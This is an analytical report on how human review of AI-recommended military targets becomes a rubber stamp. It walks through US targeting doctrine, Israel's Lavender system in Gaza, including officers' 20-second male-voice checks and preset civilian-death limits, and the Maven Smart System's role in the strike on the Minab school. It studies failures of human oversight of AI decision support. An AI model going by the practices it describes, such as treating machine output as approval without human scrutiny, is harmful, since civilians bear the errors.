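# Rubber-stamping of automated targets: how time pressure and target volume erode human deliberation

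## What is an automated target, and what is the human supposed to check?

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack and how to attack it. Analysts used to do most of the choosing by hand, from photographs, intercepted messages and informants' reports. Software now does a growing share of that work. It searches drone video, satellite images and phone records, picks out people, buildings and vehicles that might be worth attacking, and ranks them by importance. Armed forces that use it say that a human approves each strike. How much protection that approval gives depends on what the human is supposed to check and whether she can check it.

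Soldiers use the word "target" loosely. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine applies it to any area, structure, object, person or group that a force can use a lethal or non-lethal capability against. The United States has entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower. This report separates the proposal from the decision. A target nomination is a proposal, from a person or a machine, to attack a given person, building or object. It becomes a target only when someone with the authority approves it. An automated target is a nomination that software found, ranked or recommended.

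Many forces keep nominated and approved targets in a target bank, a stored list from which they later choose what to strike. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describes Israeli databases that track and update thousands of targets before a war begins. The study also finds that the procedures and people around such systems get far less attention than the technology.

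### From a sensor to a strike

In a hypothetical case, an air force is looking for rockets in an enemy country during a war. Two years ago, soldiers stored rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town there. A flour merchant has since moved in, and he runs his deliveries at night in old army trucks. Two of his drivers also supply a barracks.

The steps below come from *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting. Other countries divide the process differently, but the Joint Targeting School still teaches the main steps to American and allied staff in much the same form (*Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus*, 2026).

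Detection comes first, and software can do nearly all of it. A program that recognises vehicles goes through weeks of drone video and detects army trucks backing up to the warehouse after dark. Another program finds that two phones in the yard also turn up at the barracks. Together with the old entry about rockets, these findings give the warehouse a high score before anyone has looked at it.

An analyst then nominates the target based on the score. She opens an electronic folder, which will hold the intelligence, the plans and the legal notes, and enters "rocket storage" and a set of coordinates. Her entry is the first human input in the case, and most of the people who handle the case afterwards will read it but never see the video.

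The next step is vetting, in which intelligence agencies check whether the staff have understood what the object is and does. This step is optional in the American process. The commander asks for it when he thinks that the staff may well have mistaken the object for something else, or that it may serve civilians as well as soldiers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting everything, because that would overload the agencies and leave too few analysts for the risky cases. This is a sensible way to ration analysts, but someone has to suspect a mistake before anyone looks for it, and a folder marked "rocket storage" looks like an easy case. The commander may also go ahead despite the agencies' doubts.

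Legal review happens during what the manual calls validation. A board or similar body checks the nomination against the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's orders on when it may fire. The staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places. Specialists then choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it might hurt. Computer models have long helped with the weapons calculations, and newer software is moving into the planning around them. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Under the manual, trained and certified staff are still expected to make the harm estimate, and no one may settle the decision by that estimate alone.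 If the concern about civilian harm passes a set limit, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

When most people hear that a human decides, they think of the commander's approval. In the American process, the staff brief the commander on a draft list of targets in order of priority. The warehouse is one line on that list. The commander can approve, reject or change the list, or delegate the approval to a subordinate.

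Before the strike, the unit that will carry it out plans the mission and confirms that the object is at the location given in the target folder and that hitting it still serves a purpose. Software can track a moving target during this time. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again. Software can help them read the images. If they look closely, they may discover only at this stage that the target was misidentified and held flour.

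Several people signed for the warehouse, but all of them relied on the initial entry that called it a rocket store. The lawyer assessed the legality of attacking a rocket store, the weapons specialist modelled an attack on one, and the commander ranked it against his other priorities. Each could have done the job well and still missed an error in that entry. The number of signatures on a folder is therefore a poor guide to the number of checks.

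### Planned and sudden strikes

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which a force plans strikes on things it already knows about. Dynamic targeting deals with whatever turns up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. If a truck carrying a rocket launcher drives out of a wood, for example, the staff must find it, fix its position, track it, decide what to do about it, attack it and assess the result. When one aircraft carries both the camera and the weapon, nearly all of this can happen on that aircraft, with a much shorter round of approvals.

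American doctrine calls for the same general rigour in deliberate and dynamic targeting but allows less detail in dynamic targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider a target ready once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. The standard includes no minimum number of minutes or sources.

The two kinds tend to go wrong in different ways. The truck, which nobody has seen before, may get only a hurried look, while the warehouse may have been checked carefully but two years ago. Under the manual, intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns before the attack, especially if a long time has passed since validation, which partly addresses the problem of old checks. The term "deliberate" refers to the planning schedule and doesn't guarantee that anyone weighed the evidence.

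### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a human. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, notes that most definitions of autonomous weapons are based on this ability. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising.

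Israel's Lavender, which helped officers in Gaza search for suspected militants, and the Maven Smart System, which the United States used against Iran, both belong among the decision-support systems. (Accounts differ on how long officers spent on what Lavender gave them.)

The same weapon can leave the decision to fire to a human or fire automatically, depending on its setting and the orders that govern its use. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode an operator decides whether to fire at what the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires without the operator.

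If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, no attack follows until a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safety measures for decision support must concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what the software gives them. But users' judgment is not independent of the software, which has already filtered what they see. If it puts a warehouse at the top of the screen, for example, a user may never scroll down to what it put at the bottom.

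The argument that these systems are safer than autonomous weapons depends on the person who reviews the targets. If she approves every recommendation, a software error leads to the same strike that an autonomous weapon would have carried out, slightly later. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the reviewer can become a "passive approver" of recommendations.

### What the reviewer has to answer

In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC says that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful, though they may use software to help. That determination depends on several separate questions, which for the warehouse would be the following.

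- Is it really a rocket store? The trucks and the phones fit that idea, and they fit a flour business too. Someone would have to see what the men are unloading.
- Is the information current? The video is from this month. The only direct evidence of rockets is two years old, and in a merged score the reader cannot tell the one from the other.
- Is it a lawful target? A rocket store is. A flour warehouse that serves the town isn't, and a building that holds both calls for a harder judgment.
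- Who else is there? The merchant has a night shift, and drivers sleep in their cabs. A family may live next door.
- Is the expected harm to civilians excessive in relation to the military advantage? Lawyers call this proportionality, and it needs an answer to everything above it on the list.
- Is there a better way or a better time? A smaller bomb might do, or an hour when the yard is empty, or a roadblock.

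A confidence score from an image-recognition program helps answer the first question but hardly helps with the others. A program could be right about rockets 95 times in 100 and still provide no information about who is asleep in the yard. In a large headquarters, different people also know different parts of the answer, so a question can go unasked because each assumes a colleague asked it.

### When an approval is a rubber stamp

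A reviewer rubber-stamps a target when she would have approved it whether or not the nomination had the faults she was there to catch. The outcome of one strike can't show whether she did this, because it doesn't show what she would have done in a different case. If a targeted warehouse turns out to be full of rockets, a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. One could measure the difference over many cases using the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer detects and rejects.

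The test also applies separately to each kind of fault. A reviewer may reliably notice when a building is on the no-strike list but never notice when the evidence is old, in which case she is a real check on the first fault but rubber-stamps the second.

For the reviewer's answer to depend on a nomination's faults, she needs time to find them. She also needs information from outside the recommendation, because the folder alone lets her judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence but not whether the evidence is true. Finally, she needs the power to refuse, which means that her refusal stops or at least delays the strike and that she doesn't lose her job for it. Deliberation, in the sense that matters for targeting, means weighing a nomination under all these conditions.

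The time a person takes to approve a target is a poor measure of whether they checked it properly. Suppose an officer has watched a field through a drone's camera for three hours. A launcher rolls out, fires a rocket at a city and starts to reload, with nobody else within half a mile. The software nominates the launcher, and she approves the strike in ten seconds. That morning she rejected a similar nomination because she saw children by the road, and the strike didn't happen. Her approval of the launcher strike is real, and most of her review time, meaning the working time she spent on the nomination, came before the software nominated the target.

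Suppose a board of five spends forty minutes on the warehouse and reads every page in the folder. Every page that mentions rockets relies on the same two-year-old entry, and nobody has asked for a picture of the trucks being unloaded. The board approves the warehouse, which holds flour, just as it would have if the warehouse held rockets. Or suppose one member has a recent picture that shows sacks, and objects. The chairman thanks him, notes the objection and sends the list up at six o'clock, as always. The board then had both time and good information, but its approval was still meaningless because the objection had no effect on the list.

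### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A reviewer can have the time, information and authority to check a target and still fail to use them. One common reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what the machine did not flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes people who treat a system's output as a replacement for looking themselves and, in severe cases, prefer it to evidence that contradicts it.

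The bias produces two sorts of error. In an error of commission, the user acts on bad advice, as when the analyst sees sacks in the video but goes with the program's high score. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because no alert appeared. For example, if the program doesn't mark the house next door as inhabited, the analyst doesn't ask who lives there. Omissions are harder to notice afterwards because the file contains no bad advice.

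Automation bias is easily confused with rubber-stamping, but it is only one cause of it. The board member who saw the sacks lacked power and was not biased towards the machine. Kahn and colleagues treat over-reliance as mainly a matter of human error and training, except where an organisation's own procedures tell operators to carry out recommendations without thinking critically about them. That exception matters here because training the analyst will not fix such an order.

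People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion: they reject a machine's advice when it is right, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

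Refusals alone don't prove that a reviewer is scrutinizing targets. She could catch every bad nomination by rejecting everything the software proposes, without examining any of the evidence. To show that she is weighing the evidence, one would also need to know how many sound nominations she approved.

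## What did officers in Gaza say about approving targets in 20 seconds?

The best-known account of rubber-stamping in targeting comes from the war in Gaza. It appeared in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. Palestinian and Israeli journalists run +972 together. Abraham drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. Fortune (2024) reported that the magazine had shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage doesn't add a second set of witnesses.

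### How Lavender made its list

Before October 2023, the officers said, a "human target" was a senior militant whom the army was prepared to kill at home even with civilians nearby. To propose one, an officer had to cross-check evidence of the man's role, find his address and contact details, and then establish when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen men. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank, which meant tens of thousands of people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the army had never routinely tracked the junior members and didn't know who they were.

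The army used Lavender to find suspected militants. Its developers fed it data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. The program works out which characteristics those people share, then looks for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Nearly everyone gets a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Things that could raise a score include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address and phone number, or appearing in Hamas files, according to *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted.

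Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed with the score at which someone became a potential target. When the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the program started to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender attributed part of the problem to the training data, which included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He regarded these people as civilians, but the program had learned to treat their communication patterns as signs of a militant.

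At first officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale and essentially asked them to treat its output as an order.

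A random sample of several hundred names is a reasonable way to test a program. If the sample held 300, for example, chance alone would put the true accuracy between about 87 and 93 percent. But the test covered Lavender at only one setting, which officers then changed. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so the share of mistakes would normally rise as the list grew. That makes 3,700 people marked in error, or ten percent of 37,000, only a rough estimate. It also counts people on a list, and the officers didn't say how many of them the army attacked.

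### What an officer did in 20 seconds

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage and checked dozens every day. He had to make sure that the target was a man, mainly by the sound of his voice. The two groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice suggested that the machine had made a mistake. B. said that officers checked more thoroughly at first but stopped doing so once the system seemed to be right most of the time. They didn't have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the program had marked the man. If the voice was male, they had permission to bomb him, subject to a separate check of the expected harm to civilians.

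The voice check could catch a phone that had passed to a man's wife. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when the target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, all of whom would pass the check. The officers also described men whom Lavender had marked because they were related to a militant or had the same name and nickname as one. The check couldn't catch any man marked in error. Spending more time on it wouldn't have helped, because listening longer would only have made an officer surer that the voice was a man's.

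B. said that he'd had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Automation bias explains little of what he describes, because the protocol he followed didn't require him to look at the evidence.

Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, because in war there is no time to build a case against everyone. He accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person and that civilians would die. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and that everyone in the room, himself included, had lost people on 7 October.

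B.'s point is stronger. Grieving analysts under pressure might well get more than one name in ten wrong, but neither Abraham nor Dwoskin reports an error rate for people doing the same job by hand, so their reporting doesn't settle the comparison. The other officer is right that scarce analysts should work on the cases that matter most, but he treats a target's low importance only as a reason to check less. It is an equally good reason to strike less, especially if the strike brings down a house with a family in it. Another source called such men "garbage targets" and said he was surprised that the army wanted to bomb a house to kill one foot soldier.

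### From a name to a house

The army used tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", to find the people Lavender had marked. These programs followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) writes more cautiously that the tool "purports to" determine when a target is in a particular place. The officers said the army attacked people at home partly because it was easy, since its surveillance could link almost anyone in Gaza to a family house.

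Alerts quickly went out of date. One source described a man whom the army believed to be at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., but by then he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the intended target was not inside. Checking the name more carefully before approving it could not have caught this mistake, because it arose afterwards.

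Officers also relied on software for the separate check on civilian harm. *‘Lavender’* (2024), Transcend Media Service's reprint of the whole investigation, includes their description of how it worked. The program used a house's size and list of residents to estimate how many people had lived there before the war. It then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left, so a house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as having five. Officers compared the result with a preset limit for junior militants, which one source put at 15 civilians and another at 20 (B. said it fluctuated and at one point fell to five). To save time, nobody watched the house to see who was there. One source recalled bombing a building where several families were hiding together.

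A soldier described to Dwoskin a similar calculation for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district from the phones that connected to a nearby cell tower, and divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the system showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The formula did not account for children without phones or for phones that had run out of power.

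Officers who relied on these tools were working with averages at both stages. Lavender had been right about nine people in ten in a sample, and the neighbourhood was half empty, but neither fact was evidence about a particular man or house. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether they had killed the target and how many civilians had died with him. This check was one way to find out how well the averages held, but the sources said that, to save time, the army dropped it for junior militants whom Lavender had marked, and often didn't know whether the man was dead.

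### The army's reply

The army denied much of this in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army says it doesn't use an artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes what the journalists called a system as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, so that analysts have up-to-date information about members of armed groups. It says the database isn't a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack.

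The army adds that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules. Its procedures also require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. The army says that commanders judge proportionality on the information available before the strike, and that it doesn't attack when the expected harm is excessive. It rejects outright the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also says that Hamas operates from inside homes, hospitals and schools, that most of the army's munitions are precision-guided, and that it investigates exceptional incidents. UPI (2024) reported that a few days later an army spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged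 Hamas targets.

Both accounts could be accurate, because much of the statement concerns what the directives require, while the officers described what they did. The statement gives no minimum time for an independent examination and doesn't describe what one consists of. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary in Opinio Juris, finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant" and asks what happened after Lavender's initial identification. It argues that Lavender might have been a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if there had been enough analysts to study each of the 37,000 people.

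The army's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Three people familiar with Lavender told Dwoskin that it estimates how likely someone is to belong to an armed group. The commander of the army's data science and AI centre also publicly described a program of this kind, in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. +972 Magazine obtained the footage and slides, in which he describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that the army ranks the results and sets a threshold, and that humans make the decisions. He was talking about the fighting of May 2021, and the passages the magazine quotes don't name Lavender. The army could reply that a score doesn't identify anyone as a militant until an analyst confirms it, but the score would still be a prediction.

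### Weighing the testimony

Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, two described the fixed limits on civilian deaths, and several described the rule that a target only had to be male. Abraham cites testimony but no documents for the sample and the male-only rule.

The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *+972 and Local Call* reports what Abraham said about his informants at a journalism festival in 2025. He said some joined up after 7 October, came to believe that they were taking part in atrocities, and wanted Israelis to know. Others see nothing wrong with what they did and talk freely. A whistleblower may exaggerate, but someone who approves of a practice has little reason to make it sound careless. Abraham didn't say how many of the six were in each group. Even so, the officer who defended the error margin described much the same practice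 as the critics did, which is a good reason to believe the outline of their accounts.

The officers' anonymity is understandable because, according to Dwoskin, describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Israeli media must also submit stories about the army to a military censor, so readers can't know which details the censor removed. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told the festival audience that journalists censor themselves as well.

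A more serious difficulty is that the sources disagree about dates. According to the investigation, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another source said that officers put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking systems only a few weeks later, after Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. The 20-second protocol may have applied to few strikes if E. is right, but it could have applied to thousands if the other source is.

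Only the army's records could settle this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written nearly nine months into the war, judges from the available evidence that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims without access to the army's systems. The Associated Press reviewed company records and reported, in an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), that the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the week leading up to the Hamas attack. Such records are firmer evidence than anonymous testimony, but they measure how much the army used commercial AI, not what an officer did before approving a name.

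### Were the early reports wrong?

In a footnote to their 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues write that initial reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". Dwoskin's article, which they cite, supports them on one point. It reports that early in the war, many analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from the Gospel, a program that proposes buildings and other sites, and that this took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. An intelligence official also told Dwoskin that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation.

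Other passages in the text the NZ Herald carried are evidence against the footnote. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which is the rule B. had described almost nine months earlier. The same person thought halving the intelligence work was acceptable in a war, but added that "they sometimes cut all the work".

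Dwoskin doesn't report how long the male-only check took, so the 20-second figure still depends on B's account. Her informants may include some of Abraham's six, since most of the people in both articles are anonymous. She shows that practice varied, though. Some soldiers compared live photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database, which is much more than listening to a voice. Some of them still worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were active members at the time.

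The two investigations are consistent if units differed in which targets they checked and how carefully. The range of three minutes to five hours covers buildings as well as people, while B. described one stage in the approval of junior militants. Kahn and colleagues rightly reject the idea that every operator always had only seconds. But the article they cite doesn't show that B. was wrong, and it confirms the more important part of his account, that officers at times checked only the target's sex.

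### Who accepted the errors?

Kahn and colleagues offer another explanation in the same footnote, that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted, meaning Israel's rules of engagement. Dwoskin's article gives no such confidence levels, although people familiar with the army's practices told her that it had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would tolerate. The best evidence for the explanation is in Abraham's investigation, which reports that the army tested a sample, found that about one identification in ten was wrong, and authorised the lists anyway. One of his sources said that the army treated mistakes "statistically". B. could spend 20 seconds on a man because someone above him had already decided that the errors were tolerable.

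One argument for deciding things this way is that a commander who studies a test, knows the error rate and takes responsibility for it has made a real judgment, perhaps a better one than a tired officer makes at a screen for the fortieth time that day. On this view, human deliberation took place when the army set the policy, so it is a mistake to look for it in each approval.

However, accepting an error rate doesn't identify which man in ten isn't a militant. Someone further down has to find him, and by the officers' account nobody had that job. The explanation that commanders knowingly accepted a share of wrong names also conflicts with the army's defence that analysts independently verified each target, since that verification would have made it unnecessary to accept Lavender's error rate.

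The question is therefore whether the commanders could weigh what they accepted. Their figure of 90 percent came from a sample, and officers later moved the threshold. Former senior officials also told Dwoskin that intelligence reports to senior commanders didn't indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One doubted that the people preparing the reports knew either. A commander who doesn't know that a name came from Lavender can't take its error rate into account.

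Senior commanders did not make every important choice. One of Abraham's sources said that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He said this had made sense to him at the time but seemed like a serious decision in retrospect, and that high-ranking officers were not the ones making such decisions.

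## How are targets checked in the US Maven system, and why did the checks fail at Minab?

American forces use software called the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets and plan strikes. They used it in Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, when they struck more than 1,000 targets. One was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school for girls in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Israeli officers described a check that could not have caught most of Lavender's mistakes, but American officials, also anonymous, describe a different failure at Minab. They say that an analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, and that the military's own databases contained warnings that the intelligence was old.

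### What Maven does and where people approve

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects, because its drones recorded far more than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but pulled out after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, an American data company, then built the Maven Smart System, which brings the project's programs and data together on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system using public demonstrations, industry sources and unpublished Palantir documents.

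Maven shows the user a map. At Central Command, the US headquarters for operations in the Middle East, it combined 179 sources of data in 2024, including drone video and satellite images. Image-recognition programs put a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target. When the user selects one, Maven suggests aircraft or other weapons that could attack it and lets the user compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Before Maven, staff did this by moving information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

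Maven also includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), such models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't pick targets out of images. Katrina Manson is a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* (2026) is the main source on how soldiers use the system.

People give approval at several stages in Maven. Analysts confirm or correct the labels that the image-recognition programs assign. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day* describes a part of Maven called the Target Workbench, where operators approve or disapprove targets, put them in order and send instructions to weapons systems. The military says that a commander always makes the final decision to strike. A person who clicks "accept" could therefore be agreeing that an object is a tank, that the tank belongs on a target list,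 or that a unit should attack it.

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the system's developers counted six points at which humans took part in a decision. With Maven, computers took over three of them, and at a fourth a human only supervised. The remaining two were the decision to act and the action itself, she said in an interview for The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). Humans used to assess the collected data too, but software now helps with every assessment, so the officer who decides may depend on it for most of what they know about the target. Manson did this reporting in 2023 and 2024, largely with one Army formation, the 18th Airborne Corps, and Central Command may have arranged the work differently in 2026.

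American leaders often promise that there will always be a "human in the loop". Pentagon policy is vaguer, Manson told Hendrix. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson takes to mean something closer to supervision.

Maven could well improve human judgment by gathering data for analysts and giving them far more time to think about each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led the project, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. A headquarters could instead use the time saved to process more targets or employ fewer analysts. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. CSIS presents this as a gain in productivity and says that Maven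 speeds up decisions with no loss of rigour. But it doesn't report what share of mistakes either cell caught, so the comparison can't show whether the smaller cell was as good at noticing them.

### The officer who kept clicking "accept"

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but later changed his mind. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) treats the episode as a sign that the gap between AI-assisted and fully automated targeting is shrinking.

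The story resembles B.'s account of how officers came to check Lavender's output less as they grew to trust it. Two men in different armies, using different software, describe the same change, which suggests that people in this job easily start checking less. But one account can't show how common the habit is among American targeters. Neither GZERO Media nor Kraus reports how many targets the officer accepted, how long he spent on each, or whether any were wrong.

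Whether his checks were adequate also depends on what he was accepting. Suppose the software had drawn boxes around ten tanks on an open road. If he was only confirming the labels, ten quick clicks would have been enough, because he could see for himself that they were tanks. If he was approving the tanks for attack, the same clicks would have skipped the questions of who was nearby and how old the information was. Not knowing why the software had flagged the tanks is a much bigger handicap in that case, because he couldn't make up for it by glancing at the picture.

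The harm from such clicking also depends on the software's accuracy. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited. These figures may count objects that Maven missed as well as ones it mislabelled, so they don't mean that 40 percent of the boxes on the officer's screen were wrong. The software may also have improved since. Even so, a system with that record needed a reviewer who sometimes overruled it.

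### How a school stayed on the target list

The site at Minab was already in American records as a military facility, so image recognition does not seem to have caused the mistake. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on anonymous interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and with more than two dozen other people.

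The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that workers built walls and entrances to separate the school from the base, apparently finishing by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The Verge notes that the building also appeared online as a school.

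In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database, according to press reports that 25 senators cite in a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for the database, did not directly address its flaws when Bloomberg asked. A spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of the assigned analysts, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports. That reply doesn't address the problem, because at least one analyst correctly identified the changes but recorded them where the people choosing targets wouldn't see them.

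In late February 2026, the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on their list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The Los Angeles Times text doesn't say whether the software or a person gave it that priority.

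In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing such a list. With Maven, much of the work took several minutes. According to the officials, the site went through the usual assessments. No one from the military's civilian-harm teams looked at it, because the Pentagon had cut most of their staff and kept the teams out of the planning.

This was deliberate targeting. As with the hypothetical flour warehouse, later reviewers who relied on the old entry could do their own jobs properly and still approve the wrong target.

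### The strike and the number of dead

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, counts three missiles and says between 170 and 264 pupils were there at the time, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

The death toll is uncertain. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore for CNN in March. Bloomberg reported in September that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The senators wrote that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children, while Just Security counts at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents. Part of the difference may come from confusion over the number 168, which is the number of children in CNN's report but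 the lower estimate of all deaths in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

Fox News also quotes Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, who said in March that every figure came from sources linked to the Iranian regime. She added that the school was for children of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and that Iran was using civilians as shields. If she is right about the pupils' parents, that might explain why the school was next to the base, but it would not have made the children a military target. The US government had not confirmed a toll then, but even by the lower counts, the strike was one of the worst American targeting errors in decades.

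### The warnings

Early reports suggested that bad data led to the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The Washington Post (2026) described a probable intelligence error. If these reports are right, the strike could have happened without anyone at headquarters knowing that anything was wrong.

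In July, CNN's Zachary Cohen reported that senior commanders had disregarded warnings in important military databases that the information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. They approved some of the strikes, including the one on the school, despite these warnings, according to the summary of his article in Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026). Two of Cohen's three sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". The warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that repeatedly called for the old intelligence to be verified again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

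Many outlets repeated this report and the senators referred to it, but every version relies on the same three people. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg support it in general terms. They also describe a rush to finalise targets and missed chances to prevent the strike, but in the published text they don't describe commanders dismissing alerts. The claim about the warnings is so far less well supported than the claim about the old data, which American officials have confirmed to several news organisations.

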